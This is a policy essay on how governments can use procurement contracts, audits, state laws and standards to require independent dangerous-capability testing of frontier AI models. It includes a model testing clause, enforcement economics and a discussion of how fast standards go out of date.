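Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". He is right about data protection, since a company can't leak data it never receives, but applying the principle to model safety would exempt the company with the most control. If a contractor licenses a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles government data and so has no duties under the GSA clause. Yet only the developer could have tested the model before releasing it, or trained it differently.

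Palantir's objection is still partly right, because a contractor can't promise that another company's model will always behave safely. But the contractor can choose which models to offer and refuse to offer one without a laboratory's report. A fair contract would make the contractor responsible for obtaining the evidence and passing safety duties on to the developer, whether or not the developer sees any data.

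### Other contract models

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI deal more directly with how a system performs. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Public buyers can choose to attach them to a contract. The full version turns many of the AI Act's duties into promises to the buyer, including duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. A city could use the clauses now to get rights that the Act won't provide until its high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

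These clauses leave much of the detail to the buyer, so the city would still have to decide how accurate its system must be and how to measure that. It would also need other contract terms for matters such as payment and liability, which the model clauses don't cover. If it left the technical annexes vague, it would have little to enforce.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making puts duties on the buyer. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Federal departments have to assess each system's impact on a four-level scale, with stricter duties at the higher levels. When a department buys proprietary software for such a system, it must keep the right to access and test the software, and to authorise outsiders to review it. An independent expert could then examine a system that the department's own staff didn't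 understand. But the directive is about fair and lawful decisions, so an office chatbot that could help with a cyberattack might fall outside it.

In 2025, IEEE published IEEE 3119, a standard for organisations that buy AI. It sets out a process in which the buyer defines the problem, evaluates the vendor and the product, negotiates the contract, and monitors the supplier's performance. An agency that has never bought AI could use it to make sure it asks for test results before signing. But the standard mainly concerns how to buy, so an agency could follow it carefully and still choose a weak safety threshold.

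### A model clause for testing before release

None of these texts requires a developer to run a fixed test for dangerous capabilities before it releases a model. The clause below makes the cyber test such a requirement. A purchase contract can't forbid a developer from releasing a model to other customers, but the buyer can refuse any model that its developer released untested. A developer that wants the sale has to test the model before releasing it to anyone, which protects the other customers too.

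The buyer needs to set a start date, because the developers of models already on sale can no longer test them before release. The contractor also has to get the developer's agreement before it bids. If the developer refuses to hand over a copy without safeguards, the contractor has to offer another model. The clause is invented, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to local law.

1. The Contractor shall supply only the model version named in Schedule 1. If the developer first released that version after 1 July 2027, the tests in paragraph 2 must have taken place before any customer had access to it. For an older version, they must take place before delivery.
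2. A laboratory that the Buyer has approved, and that has no financial interest in the result, shall test the version with every tool that any customer will have, and a copy with its safeguards switched off. It shall follow edition 1 of the test suite, including the rules on attempts, settings and scoring, and send its full report directly to the Buyer.
3. If the copy without safeguards breaks into five or more of the 50 networks, the Contractor shall not supply the version until the developer has added safeguards and the laboratory, after trying to get round them, finds that it breaks into fewer than five. For a version released after 1 July 2027, the developer must also have waited for that finding before giving any customer access.
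4. The Contractor shall give the Buyer 30 days' written notice before anyone changes the model, its tools or its safeguards. It shall not supply the changed version until the laboratory has repeated the tests and the version meets paragraph 3. In an emergency, the Contractor may strengthen a safeguard immediately if it tells the Buyer within 24 hours.
5. Before signing this contract, the Contractor shall obtain the developer's written agreement to paragraphs 2 to 4, in a form that the Buyer can enforce directly. This applies whether or not the developer handles the Buyer's data.
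6. The Buyer may suspend use at any time. It may withhold payment while the Contractor is in breach, and terminate the contract if the Contractor has not remedied the breach within 30 days of written notice. After termination, the Contractor shall pay the reasonable cost of replacing the model, up to the full value of the order.
7. This clause takes precedence over the commercial terms of the Contractor and the developer. The parties may change it only by a written amendment that the Buyer publishes before it takes effect.

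## Checking compliance and enforcing it

The model clause lets a buyer withhold payment from a contractor in breach, but someone must first discover the breach. If the contractor changes a safeguard without giving notice, for example, the buyer may never find out.

### Three ways to check

An attestation is a supplier's own signed statement that it complies. The table compares it with an independent audit and with government testing.

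| | Supplier's attestation | Independent audit | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, mostly staff time | Higher, and the supplier usually pays | High for the public, which has to fund expert staff and computing |
| Independence | None | Partial, because auditors want repeat business | Independent of the supplier, but exposed to political pressure |
| Access to the model | Complete | Whatever the law or contract secures, and often only records | Whatever the law or an agreement secures, sometimes including a copy without safeguards |
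| Typical failure | The supplier overstates its compliance | The auditor checks the paperwork and misses a dangerous product | The testers have too little time, or no power to act on what they find |

Audits can fail even when the auditor is experienced. Between 1998 and 2008 the German certifier TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to the French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse to check its quality system. In 2010 French authorities found that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the product, although it had to act on signs that something was wrong. An AI auditor with the same duties could read a developer's testing policy and interview the people who wrote it without running the model.

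### Who could check a frontier model today

Certification firms such as Schellman and BSI already audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and Schellman certified Anthropic in January 2025. These firms could also check whether companies follow other required procedures, such as having a risk officer sign off on each release, but their certificates don't show how dangerous a model is.

A few private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, can test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. They have the skills to run something like the cyber test, but they usually depend on the developer for access, and sometimes for permission to publish, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Governments buying water-treatment chemicals or emergency equipment can rely on accredited laboratories and clear performance standards. Emily Royall, who led technology evaluations for the city of San Antonio,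 found no such system for AI in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (2025).

Two government institutes also test frontier models: the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Their staff can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators generally lack. However, both have relied on voluntary agreements, which developers can decline to renew. The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to do the work.

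So a buyer that wanted the cyber test today would probably have to hire a private evaluator and use the contract to secure the access.

### The new state laws

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent duty in California or New York law. The Illinois law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

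The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has sensible rules on independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself.

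The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials can ask to see the report, but apparently only with the redactions the Act permits.

The main weakness is that the auditor measures the developer against the developer's own safety framework. The Act requires the developer to publish this framework and comply with it, but largely lets the developer decide what it contains, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. An auditor could therefore find full compliance with a weak framework. This is still an improvement on a voluntary policy, because the developer can now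 be penalized for breaking the framework while it is in force. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

California instead regulates the auditors, through two laws enacted on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have created a new commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law does not.

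*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. Under the chaptered text, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire an assessment organisation or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant, but it doesn't decide the case or give the developer a full legal defence.

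AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to the final text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't audit their own work, or assign to an audit anyone who had a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must also disclose what they couldn't examine, which would help readers tell a clean result from a superficial one. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. Accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's standards.

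The legislature weakened one safeguard. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. An auditor who wants a well-paid job at a frontier developer could therefore seek one the week after signing the report.

Registration is also weak evidence of competence, because auditors supply most of the information about themselves and the state disclaims any endorsement. The agency estimated that running even this kind of scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under a 2025 version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

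Illinois will require audits but will not register the auditors. California will register auditors, but it will not require frontier developers to hire them, and its register does not have to open until a year after the first Illinois audits are due. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but for frontier models they will largely have to create those practices.

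### How the Pentagon checked its contractors

The US Defense Department has already tried moving from attestation to independent audits for cybersecurity. Its contracts required companies that handled sensitive but unclassified information to implement the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171 by the end of 2017, but the department mostly relied on the companies' own assurances that they had done so.

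In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported that an audit had found deficiencies at nine contractors. Some didn't enforce strong passwords or use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Nine companies are too few to show how common the problem was, but the contractors had already agreed to meet these basic requirements. From November 2020 the department required contractors to assess themselves and submit the resulting score, which could range from −203 to 110.

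The department had meanwhile introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check many contractors before they could win certain awards. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) traces the delays that followed. The Biden administration began a review in early 2021, and that November it cut the program's five levels to three and allowed more self-assessment. Rulemaking then took until 2025.

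MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) reports that self-assessments began on 10 November 2025 and that outside certification at Level 2, the level based on SP 800-171, was to follow a year later. On 13 July 2026, four months before that deadline, the Pentagon suspended this second phase and gave a task force 60 days to recommend changes.

The security requirements remain in force. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports that the department will enforce them through self-assessments and selected government assessments. Its contracting officers must also remove outside certification requirements from existing contracts. Almost nine years after the original deadline, the department was again relying mainly on contractors to assess their own compliance.

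Cost was the main reason for the suspension. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that some suppliers put their compliance costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and complained of long waits for audits. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses as a whole. The Pentagon argued that these costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work.

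Some of that money would have paid for security measures that contractors had been required to have since 2017. The Pentagon's 2024 rule estimated that the assessment alone would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years, compared with about $37,000 for a self-assessment. The difference is substantial for a machine shop with 20 employees, but it doesn't explain costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company that complains about the total may be showing that it had not complied before.

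Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) counts 1,717 contractors with Level 2 certificates by July 2026, about 2% of the roughly 76,600 companies that the Pentagon expected to need one eventually. Summit 7 blames the low number on unprepared contractors and denies that assessors are scarce. Both Summit 7, which sells compliance services, and the suppliers who complained about waiting times had an interest in the explanations they gave.

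### Lessons for AI

*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had drawn lessons from this programme two years before the suspension. It found that the government had struggled to match the requirements to the risk, to decide when to trust a supplier and when to verify, and to train its own staff. Outside auditing had also raised concerns about who would oversee the auditors. A more encouraging lesson was that procurement rules could make suppliers report incidents.

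CSET recommends sorting AI systems by risk and paying for audits only where the risk justifies them. Outside auditors would make up for the government's shortage of skilled staff, but officials would still make the final decision, supported by a new centre of expertise on AI standards. The government would also train its purchasing staff in AI risk management, and use contracts to encourage or require suppliers to report incidents and share information about them across agencies.

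The suspension strengthens the case for the first of these recommendations. CMMC aimed to put tens of thousands of companies through outside assessments, and their complaints stopped it. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they can easily afford $105,000. A government could audit every frontier developer thoroughly and require only a simple attestation from the small firms that resell their models. Deciding what to check is harder, because AI safety has no equivalent of CMMC's list of 110 requirements, which covers measures an assessor can readily verify, such as multifactor authentication.

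Congress has nevertheless tied AI security to the Pentagon's troubled CMMC programme. Its defence policy law of December 2025 requires a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys, covering assets such as model weights and source code. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* reports that the Pentagon must build the framework as "an extension or augmentation" of existing ones, including CMMC. This could help make developers' promises to protect their weights binding, but CMMC has not settled who checks compliance, and the new framework may have the same problem.

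### What a buyer can do about a breach

Withholding payment is usually the simplest sanction, because the agency already has the money and the supplier has to argue for it. Termination is more severe but, like suspension, can disrupt the agency's own work.

US agencies can also exclude, or "debar", a supplier from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. One agency's debarment applies across the executive branch. Debarment is meant to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers, so a company can often avoid it by replacing managers or improving its controls. Officials may hesitate to exclude one of the few developers whose models they want.

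These sanctions depend on an agency being willing to act, but the False Claims Act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. A developer that gave a reseller a fake test report could therefore be liable for the reseller's invoices. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a supplier can't avoid liability by choosing not to check whether its claims are true.

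The penalty is three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. A whistleblower who brings a successful case generally receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held the whistleblower provisions unconstitutional, though several appeals courts had upheld them.

A false statement must also have been material, meaning that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. The leading case, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts clinic where unqualified staff worked without proper supervision. The clinic had billed the state's Medicaid programme without disclosing this. The US Supreme Court held that a supplier can be liable for such an omission if it makes the bill misleading, but it called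 the materiality test "demanding". Labelling a requirement a condition of payment helps to show materiality but isn't decisive. If the government knew about a breach and paid anyway, that is strong evidence that the breach wasn't material.

Suppose an AI supplier notifies an agency, as the GSA clause requires, that it has weakened a safeguard, and the agency files the notice and keeps paying. The supplier could later cite those payments to argue that the safeguard was never important. An agency that cares about a safety term should object in writing as soon as it learns of a breach and withhold at least part of the payment.

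Three cybersecurity settlements announced by the US Justice Department show how these cases work:

- Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, agreed in 2022 to pay $9 million over claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity. The whistleblower, a former employee, received $2.61 million. The company had argued that the government knew about its shortcomings, but a judge let the case proceed because it might not have disclosed all of them.
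- MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104 under SP 800-171, and an outside consultant later put the figure at −142. The company didn't correct its score for almost a year, by which time it had received a subpoena.
- Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought the Raytheon business involved, agreed in May 2025 to pay $8.4 million over alleged failures affecting 29 contracts and subcontracts. A former Raytheon engineering director received about $1.5 million.

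These cases concerned what the companies had claimed about their security, so the government didn't have to show that hackers had stolen anything. That is encouraging for AI safety, where a buyer would like to act before a model causes harm. It also makes attestation more useful than its lack of independence suggests, because a signed score gives a whistleblower a specific claim to disprove. But the sums are small for large companies. Raytheon's parent had revenue of about $80 billion in 2024, roughly ten thousand times the settlement.

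### Why "reasonable efforts" is hard to enforce

A duty to run a specific test is easier to enforce than a duty to make reasonable efforts. A supplier that "shall have an approved laboratory run the cyber test before delivery" has plainly broken its contract if no test is run. A supplier that "shall make reasonable efforts to test for cyber risks" can say that laboratories were busy, that it reviewed the developer's published results, and that its competitors did no more. The buyer would need expert witnesses to show that this was unreasonable, and a court might disagree.

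The vague wording also makes it harder to prove that the supplier lied. In *Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that knowledge under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant actually believed. A supplier that sincerely thought its efforts were reasonable would have a good defence, even if most engineers would call them feeble. The GSA clause has this problem where it asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. A drafter who can't avoid such a phrase should add a minimum, such as "reasonable efforts, including at least one test by an approved laboratory".

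### When does breaking the rule pay?

A supplier that considers only money will weigh the cost of compliance against the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone detects and proves the breach.

In a hypothetical example, a supplier has a $4 million order, and the tests its contract requires would cost $600,000. If it skips them and the government proves a breach, it pays either $1 million (a quarter of the order) or, if a court treats the whole price as the government's loss and triples it, $12 million. Once someone detects the breach, the government has an 80% chance of proving its case if the contract states a precise duty, and 20% if it only requires "reasonable efforts".

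| Chance of detection | $1 million penalty, precise duty | $12 million penalty, precise duty | $12 million penalty, "reasonable efforts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40,000 | $480,000 | $120,000 |
| 10% | $80,000 | $960,000 | $240,000 |
| 25% | $200,000 | $2.4 million | $600,000 |
| 50% | $400,000 | $4.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Level at which testing becomes cheaper | Above 75% | Above 6.25% | Above 25% |

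With the $1 million penalty, the supplier saves money by skipping the tests unless the chance of detection is above 75%. Tripled damages make testing worthwhile when that chance is just over 6%, but the vague wording raises the threshold to 25%. Changing a few words in the contract therefore has the same effect here as cutting those damages by three quarters.

Whistleblowers are one of the cheapest ways to detect more breaches, because employees often know about a breach years before an auditor does. The Illinois Act protects employees who work on serious safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. Unlike the False Claims Act, it doesn't offer them a share of the penalty.

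The example also leaves out the cost of delaying a release, which may be a frontier developer's largest. If a failed test would delay a release and lose the developer $100 million in sales, even a $12 million penalty that was certain to be imposed would be cheaper than complying. Fines linked to revenue can be large enough to outweigh such a loss. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. With a 25% chance of detection and an 80% chance of proof, the expected fine could be as high as $120 million. A government buyer can't impose a fine like that under an ordinary purchase contract.

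## Keeping requirements current while models change

A requirement can become useless even if everyone obeys it. Suppose in two years every new model can break into all 50 networks in the cyber test. Laboratories could still run the test and buyers could still penalize suppliers for skipping it, but the results would no longer distinguish the most dangerous models from the rest.

### How fast the gap grows

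EN 18286 gained legal effect about 41 months after the Commission's request, which CMS's *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI* dates to 22 May 2023. Over nearly the same period, METR's 50% time horizon rose roughly 270-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

The comparison is rough. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the second figure is near the limit of what it can measure. The first figure comes from a table METR published before a March 2026 correction that cut recent models' values by up to 20%. A time horizon also doesn't measure risk, so the 270-fold increase doesn't show how much more dangerous models became.

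A simple formula gives the growth between two revisions of a text:

growth factor = 2^(T/d)

Here T is the time between revisions and d is the time the horizon takes to double. In recent estimates, the UK AI Security Institute put d at 4.2 months (in 2026, using an 80% success rate) and Anthropic put it at roughly four. METR's longer series, covering 2019 to 2025, gives about seven months, which serves here as a slower case.

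| Time between revisions | Growth if d is 4 months | Growth if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 41 months, as for EN 18286 | About 1,200 times | About 58 times |
| Five years, ISO's usual limit between reviews | About 33,000 times | About 380 times |

The five-year figures are not forecasts, since the trend may well break long before then. Multiplying 16 hours by 33,000 gives about 60 years of round-the-clock work, which no test could measure. Even in the slower case, 16 hours becomes about three working years. On either assumption, a capability test written today would be obsolete well before its first scheduled review.

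A drafter can also choose how much growth to tolerate and use the formula to calculate the revision interval. If the horizon is allowed to grow fourfold between reviews of the test, the interval is two doublings, which is eight months at the recent pace and 14 months at the slower one, and no formal standard in Europe is revised that quickly.

### Speeding up the committee

CEN and CENELEC tried to move faster in 2025. On 30 September their technical boards, which oversee the whole standards programme, postponed any new AI project that the Commission had not requested, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause was to last until the committee had finished the enquiry on the requested standards and dealt with the comments. The Commission had requested nothing on general-purpose models, so a proposed standard for testing them would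 presumably have had to wait too.

Two stronger measures followed in mid-October. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft without the formal vote if the national bodies approved it at the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that any comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

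Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called the decision to give the drafts to handpicked experts unprecedented and reported strong opposition from many of the specialists writing the standards. The leaders of several of the projects then asked to reinstate the consensus process, arguing that the decision broke the organisations' own rules, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025).

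CEN-CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary. It said the working groups would still receive each draft "for information and final comments", and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. But sending final comments gives experts much less influence than they had when the working group had to resolve their objections before a draft could move on. The committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of the concerns, but the decision stood.

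EN 18286 was the first test of the shortcut that lets a standard skip the formal vote, but it did not qualify. The working group had agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the national bodies then rejected it at the enquiry, both by number of members and by votes weighted for population. They also sent 1,288 comments, which the group had to work through, with a five-day meeting in London for disputed cases. Because of the negative result, CEN and CENELEC had to hold the formal vote, which closed in June.

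Skipping it would have saved about five months out of 41, but the text would have been published with more than a thousand comments left for a later edition. Nobody outside the process can tell how many of those comments mattered, but a draft that satisfied every expert in the room and then failed on both counts is a good argument for consulting outsiders.

The other standards are also behind schedule. In December 2025 the committee expected its draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to go to enquiry on 23 January 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* shows that the draft went to enquiry on 28 May, with a scope that mentions only logging. The entry lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

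ETUC reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. In slides for the Council of the European Union, CEN and CENELEC added that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. Cutting a vote doesn't address either problem, but using a small group of experienced drafters does help. That is the best argument for using such a group, which was the measure that caused the most anger.

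Some of the less dramatic changes seem more worthwhile. The committee put strict time limits on resolving comments, and the Commission agreed to assess every requested draft before the public enquiry instead of after. Officials found enough wrong with the cybersecurity draft that the drafting team had to rewrite it comprehensively. Such problems are much easier to deal with before 34 countries have commented.

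The working group on risk management also set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. The choice is understandable, because the main standard had drawn more than 400 requests to reconsider how the editors had handled comments. But companies that need a list of risks to assess will have to wait for the catalogue.

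### When the standard is late, the law waits

A law can take effect even if its supporting standards are late. When the AI Act's standards were delayed into 2026, a Commission spokesperson said that they "are not mandatory" and that providers could develop high-risk systems without them (Kroet, in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). Companies would have had to find their own ways to show that they complied.

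The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its recitals cite late standards as one reason, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the recitals, compliance without standards would have cost far more than lawmakers had expected. That is plausible, particularly for small companies that can't afford to design and defend their own compliance method.

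In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin when standards and other support were available, or on a final date at the latest. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates are the better design, because if a duty starts when a committee finishes its work, every company on the committee that dislikes the duty has a reason to keep raising objections.

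The sixteen-month postponement also increases the number of exempt products, because the Act largely exempts systems that were on the market before the duties begin. The exemption covers every copy of a given type and model. If a company sells one copy of its job-ranking software in November 2027, it can go on selling that software without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Companies selling other systems have an incentive to keep an old design, even where a redesign would make it safer.

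Other standards are also held up. The Commission must request standards on complying with the AI Act and product law together, and these are supposed to build on the AI standards already cited, but only one has been cited so far.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismisses the 2026 changes as "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels mainly bought itself time. She criticizes the Act's demands on high-risk systems, so she would have preferred lighter duties to earlier ones. But supporters of the Act could make the same complaint, since the extra time helps only if the committee uses it to finish its work.

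### Shorter documents

A standards body can publish something less than a full standard. CEN and CENELEC offer the workshop agreement, which any interested party can help write and which often takes about a year. ISO, CEN and ETSI all publish technical specifications, which need less agreement than a full standard and come up for review sooner, typically after three years at ISO and CEN. A specification can also lead to a full standard. ETSI based the European standard it announced in January 2026 on its specification on AI cybersecurity.

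Short documents are quicker to complete partly because they cover less. A committee has less to disagree about in a ten-page method for running the cyber test than in a standard on all of AI security.

Both kinds of document carry less authority than a harmonised standard. National standards bodies don't have to adopt a workshop agreement, and a small group of companies can dominate the workshop that writes it. The Commission can't cite either kind as a harmonised standard, so following one brings no presumption of conformity. A regulator or buyer can still name one in a rule or contract, but must then do the scrutiny that the committee skipped.

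### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the clearest example of a faster instrument. Work began on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025. The process took a little over nine months but still missed the Act's 2 May deadline by about ten weeks.

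On 1 August 2025, a day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission and the member states judged the code adequate. The 26 companies on the Commission's first list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

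The code was written quickly because the chairs could consult participants and then decide, without needing their agreement or a vote by national bodies. Participants often had only a couple of weeks to comment on a long draft. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which campaigners saw as privileged access. But anyone could download each draft of the code for free, whereas the committee writing EN 18286 keeps its working drafts confidential.

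The EU code of practice gives developers limited legal certainty. The 2026 regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show that it complies with the AI Act by other means. A developer that signs can point to the code when the Commission asks questions, but gets no presumption of conformity. The Act's duties are still binding, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching them since 2 August 2026.

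The code took nine months to write and can still become outdated. The Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions "as appropriate" but sets no date. Much of the safety chapter avoids the problem by calling for "state-of-the-art" methods. This requirement changes as methods improve, without a revision to the text, but compliance is hard for an outsider to check.

### A stable text with a changing annex

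Drafters can avoid that vagueness by separating lasting requirements from details that will change. In the cyber example, the main text would contain the duty to test, the laboratory's independence, the report to the regulator and the ban on release after a failure. An annex would contain the details of the test method and the number of networks that counts as a failure. The committee would then revise a short annex instead of reopening the whole document.

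The AI Act already allows updates to its definition of the most powerful models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The Commission can change that number, or add other indicators, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

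Even these safeguards cause significant delays. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 during a three-month objection period and 2.8 during a six-month one. The American toy rule, under which a revision becomes law after 180 days unless the regulator objects, would allow about as much growth as the six-month period. Such a delay is tolerable for a test revised once a year but poorly suited to one that needs changing every four months. An AI regulator could shorten the objection period to 30 days for the annex alone.

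The annex contains the thresholds that determine which models a developer may release, so whoever revises it has most of the power. Quick revisions get less scrutiny because outsiders have little time to notice a weaker threshold. The body that revises the annex should therefore publish each change with a reason and retest old models under the new edition to show whether it has become easier to pass. Developers also need to know which edition applies to them. A sensible rule is to use the edition in force on the day the laboratory starts testing, since a developer could otherwise fail a test that did not exist when it submitted the model.

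### Terms triggered by a change in the model

A contract can tie a check to an event instead of a date. The model clause for the cyber test requires a new test whenever anyone changes the model, its tools or its safeguards, and the notice periods in the GSA clause are a weaker form of the same approach. If a developer releases four versions in a year, the buyer gets four sets of results, and nobody pays for a test when nothing has changed.

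A careful buyer would also make test results expire after six months, even if nothing about the product has changed, because events outside the contract can make them out of date. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra with different harnesses suggest that a better harness can make an unchanged model more capable. If someone publishes a better harness, the old test result understates what a user can do with the same model.

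Retesting also updates only the result, not the test, so the laboratory may still be using edition 1 of the suite. A buyer that wants newer editions has to provide for them at the start. EU procurement law generally allows a buyer to change a contract without a new tender if the original documents contained a clear and precise review clause. Standard US terms for commercial products allow changes only by written agreement of both parties, so a supplier could refuse a harder test unless it had already accepted future editions. Some suppliers will charge more to accept a test they haven't seen, or will decline to bid.

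Contract terms are quick to write because a single buyer can decide them. The GSA clause took effect about seven and a half months after its first draft of 6 March 2026. GSA collected comments but didn't need anyone's consent or a formal rulemaking. This speed reduced legal certainty for suppliers, who had to follow three substantially different texts in one year. GSA could replace the third as quickly as it wrote it.

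### GOSIP and FIPS 140

The US government has twice had serious trouble keeping a technical mandate in step with the technology.

In 1988 the US government adopted the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP, a specification for computer networks. From August 1990 federal agencies had to ask for GOSIP's protocols when they bought new network equipment and services. The protocols belonged to OSI, a family of international standards that committees had been developing since the late 1970s. European governments also supported OSI, and many experts expected it to become the dominant set of network standards.

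Meanwhile, universities and companies were already using TCP/IP, the protocols that still run the internet. TCP/IP came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system, and its engineers tested changes on working networks before making them standards. OSI products were late and expensive. An agency could satisfy GOSIP by buying equipment that could run OSI, and then use that equipment to run TCP/IP. In 1995 the government dropped the mandate and let agencies choose.

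GOSIP had most of what makes a requirement binding, including a precise specification, a legal basis and a very large buyer. It failed because hardly anyone wanted the products it specified by the time they were available. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since a network protocol is worth little unless other people use it, while a safety test is useful even if only one laboratory runs it. But the case is still a reason to have laboratories use a test on real models before it becomes compulsory, and to look at how agencies use products as well as what they buy.

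FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and NIST and its Canadian partner then issue a certificate. The standard has lasted since 1994, through three editions, and suppliers take it seriously because they can't sell many of their products to the government without a certificate.

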